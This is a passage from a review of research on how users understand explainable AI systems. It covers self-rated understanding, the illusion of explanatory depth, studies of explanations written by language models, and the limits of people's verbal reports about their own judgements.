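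Neither test compared people's satisfaction ratings with their actual understanding. People who like an explanation may agree with every favourable statement about it, which would also make their answers consistent. The scale also has people rate whether they understand the explanation, which is easier than understanding the system. An applicant can understand every word of "you would have been approved with a clean record" and still know very little about the lender's rule.

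### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, found that people think they understand mechanisms better than they do until someone asks them to explain one. They named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal account of how each works. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

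People rated their own understanding higher before they wrote their explanations than afterwards. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Later studies found the same overestimation in children and experts.

Chromik and colleagues list four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overrate their own understanding. First, people overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen. Second, they can name the parts of a system and mistake this for knowing what the parts do. Third, they find it hard to tell when an explanation of a mechanism is complete, whereas they can easily tell whether they have named a capital city. Fourth, most people have little practice at explaining complicated things. All four could easily apply to a machine-learning system,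 particularly the second, because many explanations are lists of named features.

People may also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions rather than an account of radio waves. Similarly, someone with a good functional model of a chatbot might agree that they "understand how the model works" without having much of a structural model. People may also overrate their understanding because they count what they could look up as something they know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to get.

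In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings also fell for the devices they had not explained. For instance, people who had tried to explain a zipper became less sure that they understood helicopters. The usual account of the procedure, that people lower their ratings because explaining something reveals gaps in their knowledge of it, cannot fully explain this result.

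In the second experiment, some of the 327 participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, about half as much as the ratings of people who explained a device. A third experiment gave similar results with a mix of devices, natural events such as snow, and political topics such as trade with China.

When people rate their understanding of an AI system lower after describing it, some of the drop may come from being asked the same question twice, which can make them reconsider their first answer or suspect that it was too high. Failing to explain one thing may also make people feel less knowledgeable in general. A lower rating therefore does not show that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge of the system. To separate these effects, researchers need a comparison group that rates its understanding twice without explaining anything.

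### Rating, explaining and predicting a loan model

Chromik and colleagues adapted the procedure to explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders on a website where people request loans. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven features to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a payment. A table showed 16 loan requests with their predicted risks. Red shading marked features that raised the risk and blue marked those that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points from the starting value of 32%. Participants could also load other requests or invent one and see its predicted risk.

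Forty people recruited through a university took part over video calls with a researcher, and another 107 took part online without supervision. Most had little practical knowledge of AI. The online group first spent five minutes with only the predictions. Both groups then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight prediction questions, and saw how their answers compared with the model's. They rated their understanding after each stage.

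| Rating given after | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | **3.95** | 4.61 |
| Answering prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | **3.73** | **3.64** |

(Bold marks a statistically significant drop from the previous rating.)

In six of the eight prediction questions, participants chose which of five ranges, such as 0–20%, the predicted risk fell into. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Participants who had a researcher with them got an average of 2.85 questions right, and the online group got 2.66. Both groups did better than the 1.86 expected from guessing.

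Writing an account lowered ratings only in the group with a researcher. Chromik and colleagues think this is because writing exposes gaps only if people put in enough effort. Online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations and 6.7 minutes writing, compared with 9.8 and 10.9 minutes in the group with a researcher. The online participants were also more confident in their predictions, although they did slightly worse. But the two groups also came from different populations, and some people may have given more modest ratings because a researcher was watching.

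The study had no group that rated its understanding again without writing anything, so some of the drop could have happened anyway, though probably only a small part. The group with a researcher lowered its ratings by more than half a standard deviation after writing, whereas Meyers and colleagues describe the drop in their comparison groups as very small. The online ratings also hardly changed until people saw their results.

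Six participants thought aloud while they explored the table, and their comments suggest how a false sense of understanding can form. One soon decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Some remembered striking combinations, such as self-employed applicants in rural areas being high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. This mistake is easy to make with Shapley values, because the table showed how much each feature contributed to one applicant's prediction, but not which other features that contribution depended on.

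It is less clear how much people had overestimated themselves. An average rating between 4 and 5 meant they claimed to know the relative importance of the features, and perhaps a little more. Someone could know this and still fail to place an applicant's risk in the right 20-point range, since that also requires knowing how the features combine. The group with a researcher gave answers that were about one range away from the model's on average, compared with 1.7 ranges for guessing. Some people may therefore have lowered their ratings too far after seeing their results.

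The study also does not show whether the explanations improved understanding. Online participants' ratings of their own understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when they saw the explanations, but nobody answered prediction questions beforehand, so the later prediction score cannot be compared with an earlier one.

### Ratings of explanations written by language models

Several 2026 studies still rely partly or entirely on such ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether a language model can make technical explanations easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts and heatmaps that explained models for tasks such as predicting credit risk or finding faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every picture once on its own and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that described how to read the picture and what it showed. With the text, agreement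 with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. A separate experiment with 63 people and texts by the older GPT-4o gave similar results.

The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the models better, leaving that to future work. They acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. GPT-4's explanations had this effect in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where they raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

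The texts probably did help people read the pictures. Ratings rose most for the two pictures that people found hardest to understand without a text, and people who rarely used explanation tools benefited more than those who used them often. But people can read a picture correctly without understanding the model. Four of the seven pictures explained only a single prediction, yet the texts raised ratings about as much for these (0.36 points) as for the three that described a model's overall behaviour (0.32 points). A text about one faulty circuit board gives little information about how the model evaluates other boards, so people who said they understood the model may have been generalising from a single case.

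Truss and colleagues also found that people whose perceived understanding rose more tended to gain more trust. This does not establish that understanding caused the trust, since people gave both ratings together and a good general impression could have raised both. The texts also contained favourable information. According to the one about circuit boards, heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%, which is a reason to trust the system even without understanding how it works.

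Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared people's ratings with their ability to spot wrong answers. They asked 125 high-school graduates to judge answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

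The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the text it had generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the other two groups, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote either a justification of R1's answer or arguments both for and against it. People who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

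| What people saw with the answer | Rated the explanation helpful | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Justification | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People most often said that the justification had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though it was written by a different model, which had played no part in reaching that answer. They found the trace least helpful, and they may have been right, because the trace may not reflect what R1 computed either. But they must have rated the justifications highly for some reason other than having learned how R1 worked, perhaps because the justifications were clear and convincing.

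Palod and colleagues conclude that traces, summaries and justifications can all make wrong answers harder to detect, but their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and more of the right ones. Each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgements, so the higher figure for justifications and the lower one for arguments on both sides could each be due to chance.

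A high helpfulness rating can go with better judgement for one kind of explanation and worse judgement for another. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Either the helpful traces had persuaded them, or they rated traces more favourably when the traces supported an answer they already believed. The pattern was reversed for arguments on both sides, where people judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they did not.

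### Ratings that fall while test scores stay the same

Perceived understanding can also change when tested understanding does not. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 students half an hour to study a classifier. Its inputs were named only with letters so that the students could not rely on common sense. The students could generate as many counterfactual explanations as they liked, each showing a small change to the inputs that would reverse the classifier's output.

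One group had fixed settings for generating these explanations. For another, the computer varied the settings at random. The third group had sliders to control how readily each input changed, and could exclude inputs. Everyone then answered questions about which inputs mattered, what the classifier would predict for new cases, and which changes would reverse its output.

| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
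|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Rating of own understanding (out of 7) | **4.27** | 3.52 | **3.05** |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |

(Bold marks the two values in a row that differ significantly.)

Students who controlled the settings rated their understanding more than a point lower than those with fixed settings, but scored about the same on the test. They also found the task more frustrating and mentally demanding. With only about 21 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in test scores, but there is no sign of one as large as the difference in ratings.

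Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the students with fixed settings had an illusion of explanatory depth, because they had less control but felt they understood more. Another possible explanation is the wording of the statement that students rated, "I understand how the application's algorithm works". Those with sliders may have taken "the algorithm" to include the one that generated the explanations. They had more to understand, so their lower ratings could have been accurate.

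The students who felt they understood least were nonetheless slightly more satisfied on average than the others, though the difference was not significant. The researchers measured satisfaction with six of Hoffman and colleagues' eight statements. If satisfaction were mainly a feeling of understanding, as Hoffman and colleagues define it, these students should have been the least satisfied. Researchers should therefore be wary of using satisfaction scores as a substitute even for perceived understanding.

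### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still worth collecting, partly because a single question takes a few seconds to answer and needs no answer key or coders. Researchers can ask it several times during a session to find out what changes people's ratings, as Chromik and colleagues did.

Ratings may also indicate whether people will use an explanation. A correct explanation does no good if people find it too confusing to read. Hoffman and colleagues argue that ease of adoption is one of the most direct tests of a system that explains itself. They note that developers of early medical systems added explanations because doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis on faith. But shallow explanations can be enough to persuade people to adopt a system, so adoption is not evidence of understanding. Researchers should also collect ratings while people are doing the task the explanation is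 for, since preferences differed between tasks in the experiments by Buçinca and colleagues.

Perceived understanding also matters in itself because it affects whether people look for more information. People who rate their understanding highly but do badly on a test are most at risk of overlooking their own mistakes, and researchers can identify them only by collecting both measures. The two are easier to compare if they use the same units. Before a test with eight questions, for example, researchers could ask people how many they expect to get right. Someone who expects six and gets three is clearly overconfident, but it is hard to say what test score a rating of 5 out of 7 should correspond to.

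A test can also help people judge their own understanding. In the study of the loan model, 85% of the participants who had a researcher with them and 69% of those online said that the procedure had helped them do this. How far they lowered their ratings after seeing their results depended on how many questions they had got right. A short quiz with feedback might therefore be useful in training people who will work with such a model. For a researcher, however, a rating given after the results adds little to the test score, because people have just seen that score. A lower rating is also not always more accurate, since online participants who got five of the eight questions right, far more than expected from guessing, also tended to lower theirs.

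## What a user's description can and cannot show

Suppose User A tells a researcher that the lender approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor. The researcher will probably conclude that A believes this and uses it to predict the lender's decisions. That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

1. A has a stable mental model of the lender, and it guides what A does.
2. A knows what this mental model contains.
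3. A can put it into words.
4. The researcher's question did not change it.
5. The researcher understood the words as A meant them.

Psychologists have found conditions under which such assumptions fail. Most of their evidence comes from people explaining their own choices and skills, so some of it may not apply to people describing a machine.

### Answers that people make up on the spot

Someone may have no opinion about how a system works until a researcher asks. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, list several ways people might answer a general question about how they did a series of tasks. They may already know their procedure and report it. They may remember a few of the tasks and generalise from those, or redo one in their heads and notice how they do it. Or they may rely on what they know about how people ought to do such tasks. Only the first kind of answer reports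 an understanding of the procedure that the person had before being asked.

The same could happen with a question about a machine. A user who has only thought about individual applicants might recall two refusals, notice that both applicants had blemished credit records, and answer that the lender checks those records. On another day, the same user might recall two different applicants and give a different answer.

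Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment with a wheel of fortune in which patterns indicated whether the player would win. One boy could predict the result from the pattern but said he did not know how the winning and losing patterns differed. When the experimenters pressed him, he described a difference that did not match the real one. He had probably not believed in the difference he described until they insisted on an answer.

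Some beliefs do seem to last. Most of the office workers in Tullio and colleagues' study kept the same general idea of how the software worked, though they may just have been repeating their earlier answers.

An answer made up on the spot can still be informative, because people base it on their memories of the system and assumptions about it. They may well draw on the same memories and assumptions when they next predict a decision. But they may instead predict in another way, such as by recalling the most similar applicant they have seen, and never use the rule they gave the researcher. Their predictions can help show whether they use it.

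### Do people know their own reasons?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, though some may have wanted to avoid looking foolish.

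In another experiment, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on her interviewer's desk. Participants made four judgements about her and said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The table shows the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

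| Judgement | Participants' reports and the real influences | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be with clients | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants accurately reported what had influenced their judgement of a woman's intelligence, but outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups worked out what would plausibly influence such a judgement, and were right when the plausible causes happened to be the real ones. They propose that a report should count as evidence that people are aware of an influence only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

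The results are weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares average answers about only five facts, and an average cannot show whether individual participants knew what had influenced them. Ericsson and Simon also object that some of the experiments asked for information that nobody could have remembered. To know how the spilled coffee changed her opinion, a participant would have to compare that opinion with the one she would have formed without the spill, but she never formed that second opinion.

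### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

A later experiment avoided this problem by checking individual answers. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Including swaps they only reported noticing afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%.

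Some of the reasons participants gave could only refer to the swapped photograph, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others could only refer to the original choice. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. The researchers called this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, also found it with jam and tea. People noticed no more than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

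People may notice more than they report, however. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of their choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps when they explained their choices. After the researchers told them about the swaps, they correctly identified 84% of the swapped choices, including most of those they had not mentioned. Their pupils also widened more when they saw a swapped photograph, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

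Ten participants never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those photographs anyway.

This does not prove that the participants in 2005 had noticed the swaps. People in the computer experiment had five seconds to look at each photograph before they spoke, and they saw no card trick to convince them that they had chosen it. When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Some may also have identified swaps by asking themselves which photographs they would not have chosen.

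Other evidence suggests that people keep their original opinion even when they go along with a false one. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate faces, then showed them altered versions of some of their ratings. Participants missed about 41% of the changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

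For research on mental models, it matters little whether people missed the swap or noticed it and played along, because either way they gave fluent, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. A participant asked "Why did you think the lender would approve her?" may similarly give a reason even if they had predicted a refusal or only guessed.

### When reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon agree that people often give inaccurate reports, but think the cause is usually how they were asked. In their theory, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. Some of this also enters long-term memory, and people can retrieve it later, though less reliably. They can't report steps they never paid attention to, such as those involved in recognising a face. Practice also makes some steps automatic, so an experienced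 user may be able to report less than a beginner.

Researchers should therefore either ask people to think aloud or question them immediately after a single task. They should ask what people were thinking rather than what caused it, and avoid general questions that people could answer without remembering anything. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants sorted cards and gave a reason for each choice. The reason fitted the choice on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. This shows that the reasons were consistent with the choices, but not that the reasons led to the choices, since someone who chose at random could still invent a fitting reason afterwards.

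Psychologists still disagree about how often people are unaware of what influences them. Newell and Shanks critically review the evidence in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. In a commentary, Sher and Winkielman (2014) explain that studies that report unconscious influences are only as convincing as their measures of what people know. They note that these measures are often not reliable, relevant, immediate or sensitive enough. For example, researchers may ask a question long after the decision (immediacy) or about something the person didn't need to know (relevance).

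### Does this apply to beliefs about a machine?

User A can describe the lender's rule without knowing what causes A's own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including their plans, opinions and what they are paying attention to. If A sincerely says that a high income is enough, that is good evidence that A believes it, at least at that moment. The stocking and photograph experiments give little reason to doubt this.

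When researchers ask people to explain their own predictions, the answers may show what people consider a sensible basis for a prediction rather than what they used. Anderson and colleagues, for example, asked participants why they expected the game-playing agent to attack a particular object. Someone might have clicked on a fort because the agent had attacked a fort on the previous turn, but explain the choice by the fort's size because that seems a better reason.

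Users may be wrong when they tell researchers that an explanation helped them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read part of a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib for some students made no detectable difference to how moving they found the story, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the story's impact. Users who say that a saliency map helped them understand a classifier could be making the same mistake. Researchers can check by comparing these users' understanding with that of people who did not see the map.

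Nisbett and Wilson's test with outsiders is also useful for descriptions of machines. A researcher could tell people who haven't used a program only that it decides on loans, and ask them to describe how it probably works. Many would mention income and credit records. If people who have used the program describe it no more accurately, their descriptions are no evidence that they learned anything from using it.

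### Skills that people cannot describe

People can also learn to use a system without being able to answer questions about it. *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984) reports three experiments in which people controlled simulated systems and then answered written questions about how the systems worked. Practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering the questions. Spoken or written instruction improved their answers but not their control.

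One of the systems was a sugar factory. The participant chooses how many workers to employ, from 100 to 1,200, and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the output in thousands of tons, then

P(now) = 2 × W − P(before)

The output stays between 1,000 and 12,000 tons, and on about two thirds of turns the program randomly raises or lowers it by 1,000. Without these random changes, 800 workers produce 11,000 tons if the previous output was 5,000, because 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, counting workers in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. If the participant keeps 800 workers, the output falls back to 5,000 tons on the next turn, then rises to 11,000 again. In the same units, a good strategy is to choose a number of workers halfway between the previous output and the target. With a previous output of 5,000 tons and a target of 9,000, that means 700 workers,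 because 2 × 7 − 5 = 9. Someone could get a feel for this without working out the equation.

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the factory better tended to answer the questions worse. This seemed to suggest that people have two separate ways of learning, only one of which produces knowledge they can report. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) offer a simpler explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. The questions covered situations across the factory's range, such as what happens if output is 6,000 tons and the workforce rises to 900. People who control the factory well keep it near the target, so they see fewer of these situations than people who control it badly.

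The researchers supported this with two experiments. In the first, 38 students saw between 9 and 28 different changes of state in a block of 30 turns, out of 144 possible combinations of output and workforce. Overall, good controllers saw fewer changes, and people who saw more changes answered more questions correctly, although this pattern appeared only under some conditions. Some good controllers may therefore have been able to say what they knew, but the questions were about something else.

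Researchers who study machine-learning systems can underestimate what users know by asking about tasks they don't use the system for. Someone who uses a chatbot only to correct emails may know very well how it handles them, but would look ignorant if asked how "the system" deals with arithmetic or long documents.

Experiments from the 1970s that Ericsson and Simon discuss give better evidence that descriptions leave things out. People learned to recognise examples of a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted a set of new cases. A week later, they sorted the cases again using their notes, and strangers sorted them using the same notes. People's second attempts matched the strangers' more closely than they matched their own first attempts, so they had apparently used something the first time that was not in their notes. The difference was small, and it was largest in the middle of learning,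 when people's rules were most complicated. The notes may also have left things out because they were very short, averaging about eight words.

How well people describe a system also depends on their skill with language, and Block and Ragan warn that participants differ in how well they communicate. Whether people write or speak can matter too. Ericsson and Simon cite a study of creativity in which people gave different answers in writing and in speech, apparently because they censored themselves more when they wrote. Letting participants speak in their first language should reduce these differences.

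### When a question changes what people believe

Asking people to describe a system can change how they think about it. According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud may slow people down but does not otherwise change how they do a task. Asking them to explain themselves does change it, because they have to consider connections they would have ignored. A specific question can also act as a hint. Someone who has to say after every decision which inputs mattered may start paying more attention to them.

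Berry and Broadbent's results show that the effects of talking during a task can depend on what people already know. Neither instruction nor talking improved people's control of the system by itself, but the two together did. Talking may have helped people apply what they had just learned. Asking users to comment on a system after they read an explanation may therefore make the explanation look more useful than it would be to people who read it and say nothing.

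Teachers deliberately use explaining to improve understanding. In self-explanation, which the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues studied in 1994, pupils explain a text to themselves as they read so that they understand it better. Block and Ragan likewise hope that writing repeated entries will prompt users to discover things about a system for themselves. That makes such entries useful in training, but it is a drawback in research on ordinary users.

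Asking people to describe a system does not always make them more accurate. The boy at the wheel of fortune could predict the results before he gave his false description, and he would have done worse if he had then followed it. People can also become attached to an answer once they have given it. Describing a system can lower their confidence that they understand it, even if it does not change their other beliefs.

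To test whether describing a system changes users' understanding of it, researchers can have half of the participants describe the system before they predict its outputs and the other half afterwards. If those who describe it first predict better, they probably learned something from describing it.

### What the researcher reads into an answer

A leading question can prompt an answer that a participant would not have given otherwise. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways to find out whether people solving a problem had used a particular intermediate goal. The researcher could ask whether they had used that goal, ask whether they had used any intermediate goals, or let them say what they remember. People who used the goal might mention it in all three cases, but the evidence is strongest when the researcher has not suggested it. A participant who brings up credit records unprompted must at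 least have thought of them, which a yes to "Does the lender check credit records?" would not show.

Psychologists have argued for decades about what people's descriptions of their own learning can show. In some experiments, participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured approval after certain kinds of word, such as plural nouns. Participants began to say more of these words. Early researchers reported that participants had not realised why. Later researchers questioned participants at length and found that everyone who had learned was aware of the connection. Critics replied that the long questioning might have given participants the idea.

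Open questions also have a drawback, because people leave things out of their answers. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thoughts is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". The participants who noticed a swapped photograph but said nothing show that people may stay silent even about something that surprised them. Users who see a system behave strangely may also say nothing if they assume the researchers intended it.

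Researchers can also misread users who describe a system in human terms. A user who says that a chatbot "gets annoyed" may think that it has feelings, or may just mean that its replies become shorter after an insult. Programmers say that a compiler "wants" a semicolon without believing that it wants anything. A count of such phrases is therefore weak evidence of how many people think a system has a mind.

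A better method is to ask what the person expects to happen next. For example, a researcher could ask whether an apology would help if the chatbot got annoyed, and whether it would still be annoyed in a new conversation with no record of the old one. Someone who expects it to still be annoyed probably means more than that its replies depend on the preceding text, but they may just believe that the company stores information about rude users. Asking why they expect this could settle it.

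### Answers written by a language model

Participants in online studies may not have written their own descriptions. Someone who earns a fixed amount for a survey can paste its questions into a language model, and the answer may be clearer and more detailed than their own would have been. The researcher would then be studying the language model's description of a recommender or a classifier. How often this happens probably depends on the pay, the question and how easy it is to copy text, so a rate measured in one study would not transfer easily to another.

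When participants use a language model to answer, the damage depends on what they paste into it. If they paste only the question, the answer will probably describe how such systems usually work, which may score well for an ordinary recommender but badly for one with an unusual flaw. If participants in every group do this, their answers will become more alike, which may hide a real difference between two explanations. If they also paste in the explanation, the model can summarise it accurately, and the researcher may conclude that the participants understood it.

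Prediction tests do not prevent participants from having a language model answer for them. Poché and colleagues found that language models given only a description of the task could often predict a classifier's outputs quite well. An agent that controls a web browser might complete the whole session.

Researchers can make it harder for participants to submit machine-written answers by recording spoken answers or by working with participants in person or over a video call. Blocking copying and pasting may stop some people, but others can retype the text. Software for detecting machine-written text can be wrong, and it may lead researchers to exclude people who simply write formally. It would also help to give the study's materials to several language models and score their answers the same way as the participants'. If the models score as well as people who used the system, high scores in an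 unsupervised study are poor evidence that anyone understood the system.

### What to collect besides a description

How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The table uses the lender as an example and assumes that participants wrote their own answers.

| Conclusion | Is a description enough? | What else to collect |
|---|---|---|
| The person has thought about credit records | Yes, if they brought them up unprompted | Nothing |
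| The person does not know that credit records matter | No | A direct question, and predictions for applicants whose result depends on the record |
| The person believes that a high income is enough | Usually, if they say so clearly | A prediction for an applicant with a high income whom the lender refuses |
| The person learned this from the system | No | Descriptions from people who have never used it |
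| An explanation improved people's understanding | No | Results on new cases from a group that did not see the explanation |
| The person can predict the lender's decisions | No | Predictions |
| The person will notice the lender's mistakes | No | Decisions that they make with the lender's output in front of them |

Schrills and Franke point out that predictions have a weakness too, because the number a user gets right doesn't show which mistaken belief caused the wrong ones.

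Researchers can combine the two methods by asking several strangers to predict the system's outputs from each user's description alone. This adapts the experiments in which strangers sorted cases from other people's notes. A stranger who reads that "a high income or a guarantor is enough" will predict approval for an applicant with a high income, a blemished credit record and no guarantor. If the user who gave that description predicts refusal for this applicant and others like it, the user probably knows something about credit records that the description left out. If the user's predictions differ from the strangers' and are less accurate, the user may have made up the rule to answer the question, or may find it hard to apply. The strangers could add their own common sense, so they need clear instructions to follow the description even where it seems wrong.

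The order of the questions also matters. Asking about a particular case first, while the participant still remembers it, and about the system in general later is sensible. During the Second World War, the psychologist John Flanagan took a similar approach when he asked pilots returning from combat to recall an occasion when they had felt severely disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt just before. A researcher could ask chatbot users to recall the last time an answer surprised them, and what they had expected instead. Users don't need a theory of how chatbots work to answer, and with their permission, the researcher can check their answer against the saved conversation.
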